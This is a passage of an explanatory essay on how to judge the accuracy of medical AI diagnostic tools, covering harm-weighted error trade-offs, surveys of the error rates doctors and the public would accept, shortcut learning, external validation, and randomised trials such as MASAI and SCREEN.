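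With the invented figures, that threshold is 2% / 80%, or 2.5%. It is lower than 10% because only a quarter of untreated clots in the example do serious harm. The difference matters for AI tools because some estimate the chance that a patient has a disease and others the chance that she will come to harm. A 5% chance of having a clot would be too low to justify the drugs, but a 5% chance of dying from one would be well above the threshold.

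The threshold also rises if the treatment often fails, because treating the disease then does less good. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic* (2017) adds treatment failure to the model. If blood thinners prevented only 40% of the bad outcomes, the threshold for the clot would be 20%, and a doctor would need stronger evidence of a clot before prescribing them.

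### Counting misses and false alarms

A hospital that is deciding whether to use a tool has to consider its errors across many patients. If prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, the expected harm per patient is:

prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 patients are ill. Doctors with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% would miss 30 ill patients and raise 980 false alarms. A tool with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 88% would miss 10 and raise 1,176. The doctors would be right more often overall (89.9% of cases, compared with 88.1%). But the tool would miss 20 fewer ill patients and raise 196 more false alarms, so it would do less harm if a miss does more than 9.8 times as much harm as a false alarm.

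In the table, one false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm. The last column shows how far the tool's sensitivity could fall, if its specificity stayed at 88%, before the tool did more harm than the doctors.

| A miss is as bad as | Harm from doctors' errors | Harm from the tool's errors | Lowest acceptable sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 false alarms | 2,480 | 1,676 | 87.0% |
| 10 false alarms | 1,280 | 1,276 | 94.8% |
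| 5 false alarms | 1,130 | 1,226 | None |

The tool needs less sensitivity when misses are more harmful because it starts out more sensitive than the doctors. Its advantage grows with the harm each miss does, so it can lose some sensitivity and still be better than the doctors. If the tool had been more specific than the doctors but less sensitive, making the disease more serious would have counted against it.

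In the last row, the tool does more harm than the doctors, and its false alarms mean it would do so even if it never missed anyone. This could happen if every flagged patient had major surgery. Removing a healthy organ might be a fifth as bad as missing a tumour, whereas an unnecessary scan might be a fiftieth as bad or less. At a ratio of one fifth, the tool's specificity would have to rise to about 89% for it to do no more harm than the doctors at its present sensitivity. The hospital could also require a biopsy before any operation, so that most false alarms led to a biopsy instead of surgery. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends mainly on what doctors do next, which a hospital can change without changing the software.

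The tool flags 216 more patients than the doctors do, and 20 of them (9.3%) are ill. If doctors treated everyone it flagged, the tool would be worth using for any disease with a treatment threshold below 9.3%. For the invented clot, it would be just worth using if the threshold were 9%, but would fall just short at 10%.

The tool is harder to justify when the disease is rarer. If only 20 of the 10,000 patients were ill, it would avoid 2 misses and add about 200 false alarms, so a miss would have to be at least as bad as 100 false alarms for the tool to be worth using. A tool that is clearly worth using on patients with symptoms may therefore do more harm than good when a hospital uses it to screen people without symptoms for the same disease.

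Real tools can have much better ratios than the invented one. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a review of 20 studies, includes one in which a tool detected 70 of 76 cases and local radiologists detected 25. Among the 3,629 people without the condition, the tool raised 198 false alarms and the radiologists raised 25. The tool therefore found 45 more cases and raised 173 more false alarms, or fewer than four for each extra case. That exchange would be hard to object to if the disease were serious and the next step were only another test.

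### What a higher requirement could mean

Prince and Savulescu say that doctors need more accuracy when a condition is serious. This could mean that a tool should miss fewer cases, even if it raises more false alarms. Developers can often achieve this without building a better tool. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* notes that they can adjust the probability at which an algorithm raises a flag, trading specificity for sensitivity.

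Very high sensitivity can come with many false positives. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses tools that would report clear X-rays without a radiologist. Some studies set the threshold so that sensitivity exceeded 99%, but specificity then fell to between 28 and 67%. At 28%, the tool would wrongly flag 72 of every 100 healthy people. Doctors interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that AI tools tend to favour sensitivity and so produce more false positives. Whether that is a fault depends on what a false positive leads to. In prostate cancer, it can lead to a biopsy, which is much worse than a second look at an X-ray.

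"More accuracy" could also mean an absolute standard, such as a sensitivity of at least 98% for any life-threatening disease. Such a standard could exclude tools that outperform doctors, because doctors are much better at finding some deadly diseases than others. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* cites miss rates from 2.2% for heart attacks to 62.1% for spinal abscesses, infections near the spinal cord that can paralyse a patient. A tool that missed 10% of cases would be much worse than doctors at finding heart attacks but far better at finding abscesses, missing 100 of every 1,000 while doctors missed 621. The 98% standard would rule the tool out for both diseases, and 521 more of every 1,000 patients with abscesses would go undiagnosed.

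A looser absolute standard has the opposite fault. If regulators required a tool to find only 90% of heart attacks, the same tool could replace doctors who find nearly 98%. A hospital avoids both mistakes by comparing the tool with the care its patients would otherwise get, and counting false alarms as well as misses.

The article on reporting clear X-rays suggests that a tool working alone should show "non-inferiority" to the standards that the UK's Royal College of Radiologists sets for human reporting. Non-inferiority means that any shortfall against the standard is no larger than a margin chosen in advance. For a serious disease the margin needs to be narrow, because a margin of two percentage points in sensitivity could allow 20 extra misses for every 1,000 patients with the disease.

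The label "non-inferior" can also hide a poor result. The review of point-of-care imaging applies it to a tool that missed more cases and raised more false alarms than a radiologist. The tool detected 53 of 56 cases and cleared 554 of 702 healthy people, while the radiologist detected all 56 cases and cleared 612 healthy people. A statistical test showed no clear difference in their overall performance. That is weak reassurance for a serious disease, because a study with only 56 cases could easily miss a difference that matters.

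This suggests a third meaning for the demand, that doctors should have stronger proof before they rely on a tool for a serious diagnosis. Suppose researchers test the tool from the worked example on 200 ill patients and it detects 190. Its true sensitivity probably lies between about 91 and 97%. If it had detected 19 of 20 patients, the result would also be 95%, but the true figure could be as low as 76%. When a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the tool needs a sensitivity of 87%, so only the larger study is reassuring. When a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, the tool needs 94.8%, and neither study is large enough.

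The amount of proof needed depends on how serious the disease is and how close the choice is between the tool and doctors. Seriousness matters because choosing wrongly leads to more deaths, which justifies a bigger study. Asking for more proof is easier to defend than setting a high absolute standard, since it doesn't reject a tool that is known to be better. But if the tool is better, patients continue to suffer from the doctors' extra misses until the study ends.

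### How much harm doctors' errors do now

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a calculation by Newman-Toker and colleagues that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people in the United States each year. Fifteen conditions account for more than half of these harms. Sánchez also cites an estimate by Singh and colleagues that errors occur in 5.08% of outpatient diagnoses, affecting about 12 million American adults a year.

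The rate may be higher among hospital patients. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* found errors in 52 of 347 patients, or 15%. Five of the 52 suffered major harm and 30 moderate harm, most often after doctors missed or delayed diagnosing an infection or cardiovascular disease. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* cites 35.6 cases of avoidable significant harm per 100,000 patients a year in UK general practice. Diagnostic errors cause around 60% of these, or about 21.

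These studies define errors and harm differently, so the gap between the American and British figures isn't evidence that the quality of care differs. They also don't show how much of the harm AI could prevent, because a tool may miss the same difficult cases that doctors miss. They do show that a hospital cannot avoid diagnostic harm by refusing to use AI, so it has to choose between the errors its doctors make now and the errors they would make with the tool.

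### What Swedish doctors and the public demand

Most people seem to want AI to do better than this baseline. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues posted a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults across Sweden in 2025, and 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied. The questionnaire covered three tasks: deciding whether to refer a patient with chest pain, deciding whether to refer one with a sore throat, and detecting a heart attack on an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Respondents read how well humans perform each task, then stated how many patients an AI system should be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily.

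The results for chest pain were:

| | Nurse's performance | Physicians required | Public required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies correctly referred, of 100 | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Non-emergencies wrongly referred, of 100 | 66 | 50 at most | 50 at most |

The public and physicians both required AI to outperform humans on the ECG and even on the sore throat, which is usually a minor complaint, so they did not reserve the higher standard for deadly conditions. But University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* reports that expectations were especially high in serious situations such as chest pain, where many members of the public wanted no missed cases and physicians accepted a small margin of error.

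If a hospital adopted the physicians' figures as a rule, it could reject a tool that was better than the nurse on both measures. Suppose a tool correctly referred 94 of 100 emergencies and wrongly referred 40 of 100 other patients. It would miss 10 fewer emergencies than the nurse and make 26 fewer unnecessary referrals, but it would fail the rule by one patient. The public's requirement that a tool catch all 100 emergencies would exclude almost any useful tool. Rasmus Arvidsson, one of the researchers, points out in the university's account that anyone can build an AI that never misses a serious disease by having it classify everyone as sick.

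The questionnaire asked for separate limits on misses and unnecessary referrals, so the answers don't show how many unnecessary referrals people would accept to prevent one miss, which a hospital would need to know for the calculation above. Someone who wants no misses and someone who would accept five might choose the same tool if offered two real ones. Response rates were also low, so people with strong opinions about AI may be overrepresented, particularly among the public.

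Doctors also set standards for themselves that they don't always meet. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* reports a survey of general practitioners in the Netherlands about missed cases of acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related emergencies). Most would accept a missed diagnosis rate of 0.1 to 1.0%, but the estimated current rate is 0.5 to 5.0%. The error rates people call acceptable for a dangerous disease may partly reflect what they wish medicine could achieve. That would explain some of the demands on AI without assuming any special distrust of machines.

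### Whether AI should meet a different standard from doctors

*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey in a Copenhagen radiology department that had begun using software to diagnose osteoarthritis of the knee. The software misclassified its first patient, and the team members were surprised by how sceptical they became. They then asked colleagues at a morning meeting what error rate they would accept from humans and from AI on this task. The average answers from 44 people were 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

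Neither humans nor the software met the standard that survey respondents set for AI. Human readers had error rates of 10 to 14% in earlier research on knee osteoarthritis, and the software had a rate of 13% when researchers tested it on outside patients. The survey was small and informal, and it included secretaries as well as radiologists. A mistaken diagnosis of a worn knee doesn't threaten anyone's life, so fear of a fatal error cannot explain why respondents were stricter with the software. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that staff forgive a colleague they know and like more readily than a machine, and fear errors they cannot predict.

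Women in Sweden gave similar answers about a much more serious disease. In interviews for *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, they were far more willing to accept a radiologist missing a cancer than AI missing one, because they felt that people naturally make mistakes and technology should not. This is a weak argument for holding AI to a higher standard, because a missed cancer does a woman the same harm whether a radiologist or AI missed it.

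Two of the women gave a better reason. They said that an AI system's errors could be catastrophic because they are systematic, while one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage. This doesn't mean that the tool must have a lower error rate. If a country's radiologists together miss 15% of cancers and a single tool misses 5%, more women benefit from the tool, even though its errors all have the same source. But if the 5% estimate is wrong, it is wrong for every woman in the country at once, and a second reading by the same software wouldn't protect them. This is a good reason to ask for stronger proof before a tool replaces many different readers, and to keep some readers who don't depend on it.

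Some professionals don't require AI to outperform them. In *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, 48% of cardiologists would accept AI that was comparable to the average clinician, 28% wanted it to match an expert, and only 7% wanted it to exceed one. The Swedish physicians seem much stricter, but the two surveys asked different questions. Physicians may accept "as good as the average clinician" more readily than a stated number of missed emergencies, even when both describe the same performance.

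In *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, the philosophers Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue that lower cost and greater speed can each be a reason to accept a tool that is somewhat less accurate than the best clinician reasonably available, even for deadly diseases. They choose this benchmark over the best clinician in the field because nobody can expect one person to make every diagnosis.

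The argument from cost is that a hospital can spend the money it saves by using AI on other patients. Mainz and colleagues cite a study of screening for diabetic eye disease in Singapore, which found that AI could save about $15 million a year by 2050 without any loss of accuracy. They accept that some trade-offs would be wrong, such as using a slightly less accurate test for stomach cancer to fund better treatment of broken ankles. Many people would think this unjust to the cancer patients, even if it helped many more people with broken ankles. Mainz and colleagues therefore base their argument on cases where accepting less accuracy for a milder disease frees money for better care of a worse one. This makes the argument least useful for serious conditions, since they are usually the ones that should receive the savings.

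Their argument from speed applies directly to serious diseases. They discuss Sepsis Watch, a system that predicts sepsis a median of five hours before doctors would see clear signs. According to figures they cite, each hour's delay in treatment raises the risk of death by roughly 8%. In an invented example, doctors assess 100 patients and make five misses and five false alarms. The five missed patients die, as do ten whom the doctors diagnose correctly but too late. A faster tool makes ten misses and ten false alarms. The ten missed patients die, but all those it diagnoses correctly are treated in time and survive. With the tool, 10 patients die instead of 15, even though it makes twice as many errors.

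The example shows that counting errors isn't enough when a disease is urgent, because a correct diagnosis does little good if it comes too late. But it doesn't quite show that the tool deserves a lower standard, because it compares the tool's early answers with the doctors' later ones. The doctors would presumably have detected far fewer cases at the earlier time, so the tool is more accurate when treatment would help most. A hospital could also run the tool first and have doctors examine everyone later, which might save some of the ten patients the tool missed. Mainz and colleagues leave this out because they chose to consider systems that decide alone.

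The argument also depends on treatment being fairly safe. Mainz and colleagues say that antibiotics and fluids have no significant side effects for an individual patient. That seems too strong, and some of the doctors in Durán and Jongsma's example of the premature baby would disagree. If each of the tool's extra false alarms led to a risky operation, its speed might not make up for the harm.

Neither a higher nor a lower standard for AI seems right as a general rule. A hospital can apply the same calculation to doctors and software if it includes the harm of delay in the harm of an error and counts all the patients affected. A slow, accurate doctor may then be better in some cases, and a fast, less accurate tool in others. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* ends with a similar answer, "Not necessarily", provided that the tools keep to reasonable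 standards and help understaffed departments.

### Who decides how bad a miss is

All these comparisons depend on a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes that developers currently largely set the performance targets, and that it is often unclear whether they consider users' preferences. The recommendation a patient receives may therefore depend on a developer's view of which risks are worth taking.

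Birch, Creel and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2022 that patients' values should determine the threshold, meaning the probability of disease at which the software recommends follow-up. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes the three approaches they compared. In the usual one, the threshold is fixed, and the doctor sees neither it nor the patient's probability of disease. In the second, the software adjusts the threshold to the patient's attitude to risk but still gives the doctor only a recommendation. The researchers prefer the third, in which the software also reports the probability, and the doctor uses it together with what she knows of the patient's wishes. Patients in focus groups at Stanford and Washington University also rejected the approaches that left the doctor out.

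To find out what patients want, Birch, Creel and colleagues would give them a short questionnaire before the examination. It might ask whether they would rather risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumour than risk missing a cancer. Djulbegovic and colleagues show how the formula could include an answer. They multiply the harm of treatment by a number for how bad the patient considers it compared with the harm of the disease. In the clot example, the threshold was 10% for a patient who thought a serious bleed was as bad as the damage from a clot. Her threshold would be 20% if she thought the bleed was twice as bad, and 5% if she thought it was half as bad. Two patients with the same scan and the same 12% chance of a clot could therefore reasonably choose differently.

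The doctor needs only the probability to take account of such differences, and a black box can provide it as easily as an interpretable model can. But she should report that probability honestly to every patient. A patient who strongly wants to avoid surgery may choose to ignore a 12% chance of cancer, but the doctor would be wrong to tell her there is nothing to worry about.

A hidden threshold can reflect a value judgement that few patients would accept. Stanford HAI illustrates the usual approach with software that recommends follow-up when the chance of cancer is above 80%. By Pauker and Kassirer's formula, that threshold makes sense only if unnecessary follow-up does four times as much harm as failing to follow up a real cancer. This might be true if follow-up meant a very dangerous operation on a frail patient, but hardly if it meant another scan. The 80% is only an illustration, but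 a doctor who saw only the recommendation could not tell that such a choice had been made.

Personal thresholds have limits. An unconscious patient can't fill in a questionnaire, and the patient in the opening case came to have her cancer staged, so nobody would have thought to ask her about clots. If one patient wants every small risk investigated, the extra scans take up scanner time that others may need more urgently. A hospital will still have to set a default threshold for patients it cannot ask and a limit on what others can request.

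A personal threshold also helps only if the probability is right for that patient. For example, a woman may want drugs only if her chance of a clot is at least 10%. If the software reports 12% when the true chance for patients like her is 4%, she will agree to drugs that, by her own values, she should have refused.

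## Whether a tool stays accurate in real clinics

Hospitals have relied on software with larger errors than this. The best-known example is a sepsis model from Epic, whose patient-records system is among the most widely used in the United States. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021, when Wong and colleagues tested it on patients at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* gives its sensitivity as 33%, meaning it missed two of every three patients with sepsis, and its positive predictive value as 12%, meaning about seven in eight of its alerts were false.

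Wong and colleagues discovered this by comparing the model's scores with what happened to the patients, which any hospital with good records could have done without looking inside the model. In 2022 Epic released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Another Michigan team reported in 2024 that the original model did little or no better than guessing when the team excluded scores from after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. Its scores had partly reflected the doctors' own suspicions, so it was least useful before those suspicions arose, when a warning would have helped most.

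Neither an explanation nor a patient's consent would have made this model fit to use. All three views therefore depend on evidence that a tool works where doctors use it. Researchers can test a tool on stored data, then on patients from other hospitals, then alongside doctors who don't see its output, and then in a randomised trial. After that, hospitals have to keep monitoring it.

### Stored data and shortcuts

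Developers usually first test a tool on old scans or records for which they already know the diagnosis. Such tests are quick, put no patient at risk and can include far more ill people than a clinic sees in a year. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) used the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women whose breast cancers had appeared between screenings. An AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and two radiologists judged whether any sign of the cancer was visible and whether the system had marked the right place.

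A test like this can show that software might have drawn attention to cancers that radiologists missed, but not whether a radiologist would have called those women back. Because all 429 women had cancer, it also can't show how many healthy women would have had a false alarm.

A model can also score well on stored data by relying on something other than signs of disease. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American institutions. About 34% of the X-rays from one showed pneumonia, and about 1% from the other. Ranking patients by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.86. The network reached 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but only 0.82 on X-rays from a third.

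This is an example of a shortcut, a feature that occurs with the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. Zech and colleagues showed that a network could identify almost perfectly which institution an X-ray came from. Heat maps suggested that it used, among other things, the metal markers that staff place at the edge of the image. In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found similar faults in models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The models did much worse on images from other hospitals. The researchers traced part of the problem to text labels and patient positioning by using saliency maps and altered images.

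In both cases, the drop in accuracy at other hospitals revealed a problem, and looking inside the models helped to explain it. But testing at another hospital may not expose a shortcut if the same cue is present there. For example, if hospitals everywhere use portable X-ray machines for their sickest patients, a model that recognises portable images will look accurate at all of them. But it may miss disease in a patient who is well enough to walk to the X-ray room. Someone inspecting the model might notice this, as researchers noticed the asthma rule in the pneumonia project.

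Researchers can also find such faults without inspecting the model. Once they suspect a shortcut, they can cover the label on an X-ray and see whether the answer changes, or compare the results for portable and fixed machines. Another method is to test a model on invented patients. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites research in which hospital models failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Berz attributes such failures largely to training on old records without knowledge of physiology, which leaves models unprepared for patients with very abnormal vital signs. These patients are in the most danger, but they are rare, so an overall accuracy figure can hide the fault.

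### Patients from elsewhere

*Implementation of AI in Precision Medicine* (Bender, Faraj and Bhardwaj, 2025) reviewed 108 articles and found reports that models trained at one institution performed inconsistently at others. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm for the early diagnosis* (Champetier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a Korean model on 12,630 people who had come to European emergency departments with chest pain. The model estimates the probability of a heart attack from a single ECG. Its AUC was 0.91 in Korea, but 0.79 and 0.84 in the two European groups.

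The developers had chosen a threshold for ruling out a heart attack that was meant to give 99% sensitivity. In Europe the sensitivity was about 97.5%, and the model missed 57 heart attacks. It could rule out a heart attack in only 14 to 19% of patients. A standard blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, did much better than the model, with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.94. Adding the model to the blood test raised the AUC only to about 0.95.

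The tool gives a probability but no way to identify the ECG features behind it. Champetier and colleagues could still explain part of the drop by testing the tool's outputs alone. In the Korean data, 5% of heart attacks were type 2, in which the heart gets too little oxygen for a reason other than a blocked artery. In Europe the figure was about 20%, and these were the attacks the tool most often missed. When the researchers reduced the share of type 2 attacks to match the Korean data, the tool missed fewer heart attacks.

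Results were also weaker in people over 75, people with kidney disease and people who came to hospital soon after their pain began. Doctors might particularly want help with patients who have left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical system that makes an ECG hard to read, but the AUC for these patients was only 0.68 to 0.73.

The tool's AUC was about the same for women and men, but women made up 36% of the patients and 56% of those whose heart attacks the tool missed. If women also had 36% of the heart attacks, the tool missed about 3.8% of theirs and 1.7% of men's. Champetier and colleagues advise caution because these percentages rest on only 57 misses. But a hospital that checked only the AUC would have no reason to look for a difference. An equal AUC means that the model ranks patients equally well within each sex, but it can still give women with heart attacks lower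 scores than men with heart attacks, so that a larger share of the women fall below the threshold.

### How many patients a test needs

Small numbers are a general problem in testing tools for serious diseases, because most of these diseases are rare. Suppose a tool misses nobody in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, since it may have been lucky. If the true rate is m, the chance of no misses among n ill patients is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible, with 95% confidence, is the one that would make such luck a 5% chance:

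(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n

| Ill patients tested, with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate | People to test if 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,500 |
| 100 | 3% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 15,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150,000 |

Only patients with clots count in this calculation, however many healthy people the test includes. The Dublin hospital recorded only 32 clots in four months. At that rate, it would need more than three years to collect 300, and the tool would have to miss none of them.

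A few misses in a large test can be better evidence of a low miss rate than none in a small one. Champetier and colleagues looked separately at STEMI, a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment to reopen an artery. The tool missed none of about 154 STEMIs in one European group and 3 of about 481 in the other. Under the rule, the first result shows only that the miss rate is probably below 1.9%. By the same method, the second shows that it is probably below 1.6%.

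A tool's accuracy needs to be measured separately in each subgroup. About 4% of the European patients had left bundle branch block. If 18% of them were having heart attacks, as in the whole sample, researchers would have to test about 42,000 people with chest pain to find 300 heart attacks in this subgroup. Few hospitals could do this alone, so doctors will often have to judge a tool without good evidence about patients like theirs. The bound also applies only to patients like those in the test, so a tool that missed none of 300 heart attacks in Seoul might miss many in Basel.

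### Running beside doctors

A hospital can learn how a tool performs on its own patients by running it without showing doctors its answers. SCREEN, a trial of electronic sepsis alerts in five hospitals, used a similar method on its comparison wards, where the system calculated alerts but kept them hidden, according to Critical Care Reviews. These hidden alerts occurred for 17.6% of the patients on those wards, according to *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*. A hospital that knows this figure in advance for its own patients can work out whether its nurses could respond to that many alerts.

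Silent running also produces the disagreements that matter most to the radiologist with the disputed flag. The best recent evidence on them comes from *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), though the study was not fully silent because the AI was available throughout. Five NHS trusts ran a tool on 93,326 chest X-rays requested by general practitioners and other primary care staff. The tool's result differed from the radiology report for 30% of them, and experts then reviewed most of these disagreements.

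The tool flagged a nodule (a small spot that can be an early cancer) on 7,089 X-rays in this group, and the experts agreed on 1,306 of them, or 18%. The share is probably lower for disputed nodules, because some of these X-rays were in the group due to a disagreement about something else, such as the size of the heart, and the radiologist may have seen the nodule too. For a collapsed lung, the experts agreed with only 11 of the tool's 458 flags.

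An 18% chance of a nodule could justify a CT scan but not an operation. The radiologist in the opening case can't use this figure to judge how often a disputed clot is real, because the disease, the scan and the software are all different. But it shows that a hospital can measure how often disputed flags are right, and that flags can be much less reliable when a doctor disagrees with them than a tool's overall record suggests.

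The experts weren't always right either. Doctors later diagnosed lung cancer after 150 of the X-rays on which they had rejected a nodule flag, although the cancer may have been somewhere else in the lung. The study also followed the 558 people with lung cancer to see how long their diagnosis took:

| | Radiologist reported something abnormal | Radiologist reported a normal X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Tool found something abnormal | 450 people, median 38 days | 53 people, median 106 days |
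| Tool found nothing abnormal | 22 people, median 50 days | 33 people, median 177 days |

The 53 people in the top right corner might have had an earlier diagnosis if somebody had acted on the tool's output. That is more than twice the 22 whose X-rays only the radiologist called abnormal. But the tool flagged many more healthy people, so this is not evidence that it was the better reader. Woznitza and colleagues state in their summary that expert review found something to act on in 6,750 disagreements, but nobody reviewed 1,756 of these. The experts found something to act on in the other 4,994, or 19% of the disagreements they examined, and most of these were minor findings for a general practitioner to follow up.

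A silent run, in which doctors don't see the tool's answers, cannot show what they will do once they see them. They may ignore correct alerts or follow wrong ones, and the hospital may have no scanner free when an alert arrives. To find out whether the tool helps patients, researchers must compare patients whose doctors have it with patients whose doctors don't.

### The Swedish mammography trial

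The strongest evidence for any AI tool used to diagnose a deadly disease comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10.

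| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last one. They include cancers that screening missed, so their rate is a better test of the tool than the number of cancers it helps to find. The trial was designed to show that AI did not raise this rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues therefore showed that AI was not much worse on this measure, and probably no worse, but they did not show that it was better.

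The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. For every 1,000 women, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and those women gained from an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity. Somewhat reassuringly, the increase was in invasive cancers, not in those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which are more often harmless. But as Sánchez points out, MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so nobody yet knows how AI affects either.

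In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram and could disagree with the software. The hospitals relied mainly on its low scores, which let them skip the second radiologist's reading and cut the reading work by 44%. MASAI is good evidence that hospitals can safely rely on an unexplained low score in this limited way. It does not show what a radiologist should do when the software marks a cancer that she can't see.

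Other researchers tested that use more directly in a study called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the software's score was high enough, the case went to a meeting of experts even when neither radiologist had found anything, but the unexplained score alone was not enough to call a woman back. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this approach worked better than conventional reading.

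### Trials in lung cancer, stroke, heart disease and sepsis

The chest X-ray study, LungIMPACT, was also a randomised trial, and its main result was that the software did not clearly speed up CT scans or diagnosis. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* reports that earlier tests had found the tool highly sensitive and specific. In the trial, the software moved abnormal X-rays to the front of the queue on randomly chosen days. Radiologists reported X-rays sooner on those days, after a median of 34 hours instead of 47. But patients waited 53 days for a CT scan either way, and lung cancer diagnosis took 44 days with the software and 46 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

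Having an X-ray read 13 hours sooner makes little difference when the patient then waits weeks for a CT scan. In earlier research by some of the same team, radiographers read each X-ray at once and could send the patient for a CT scan the same day, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. Because the AI was available in both groups, LungIMPACT tested only how X-rays were queued and doesn't show whether AI helps radiologists find more cancers.

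A trial in 77 Chinese hospitals had a better result. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports on 21,603 patients whose stroke was caused by a blocked artery. About half of the hospitals received software that analysed brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatments. Within three months, 2.9% of their patients had another stroke or a heart attack, or died of vascular disease, compared with 3.9% in the other hospitals. Disability and deaths from all causes did not differ significantly.

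The software only advised doctors, and diagnosis was only part of what it did. Guidelines already recommend drugs that prevent second strokes, and the software may have helped mainly by reminding doctors to prescribe them. One physician who rated the trial noted that benefits should be largest where care often departs from guidelines. The trial by Zhang and colleagues is good evidence that the software as a whole helped, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the unexplained reading of scans.

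*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports a randomised trial in which software warned doctors about patients with high-risk ECGs. Among those patients, 0.2% died of heart disease when doctors got the warning and 2.4% when they did not. This is close to what London asks for, a tool that appears to save lives, although the researchers say they have yet to work out how. However, cardiac death was a secondary outcome and the estimate is very imprecise, with a reduction in risk somewhere between 44% and 99%. By contrast, *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* found ten studies of AI for detecting heart attacks, with 94,510 participants, and all ten were observational.

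Sepsis is the clearest example of why randomisation matters. A system called TREWS monitored more than 590,000 hospital visits, and the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose doctors responded to its alert within three hours than among the others. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* rates this study at serious risk of bias. Doctors may respond faster when a patient obviously has an infection or when the ward has enough staff, and such patients might do better even without an alert.

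Comparisons over time can mislead too. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a case in which deaths seemed to fall after a hospital warning system was introduced. When researchers compared this with the trend among patients not exposed to the system, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out the possibility that it had no effect. The same review includes one randomised study in which machine-learning alerts for sepsis lowered mortality and another that found no material effect. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports a Thai trial in which 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour when doctors had an alert, compared with about 60% when they did not.

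SCREEN, the largest randomised trial of sepsis alerts, tested alerts based on qSOFA, a score simple enough for a nurse to calculate mentally. It gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. The trial included 60,055 patients and found that their risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower on wards with visible alerts. It did not compare qSOFA with a more complex model, so a black box might do better still. But a hospital that wants to reduce deaths from sepsis has stronger evidence for this simple score than for most black-box alternatives.

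### Language models

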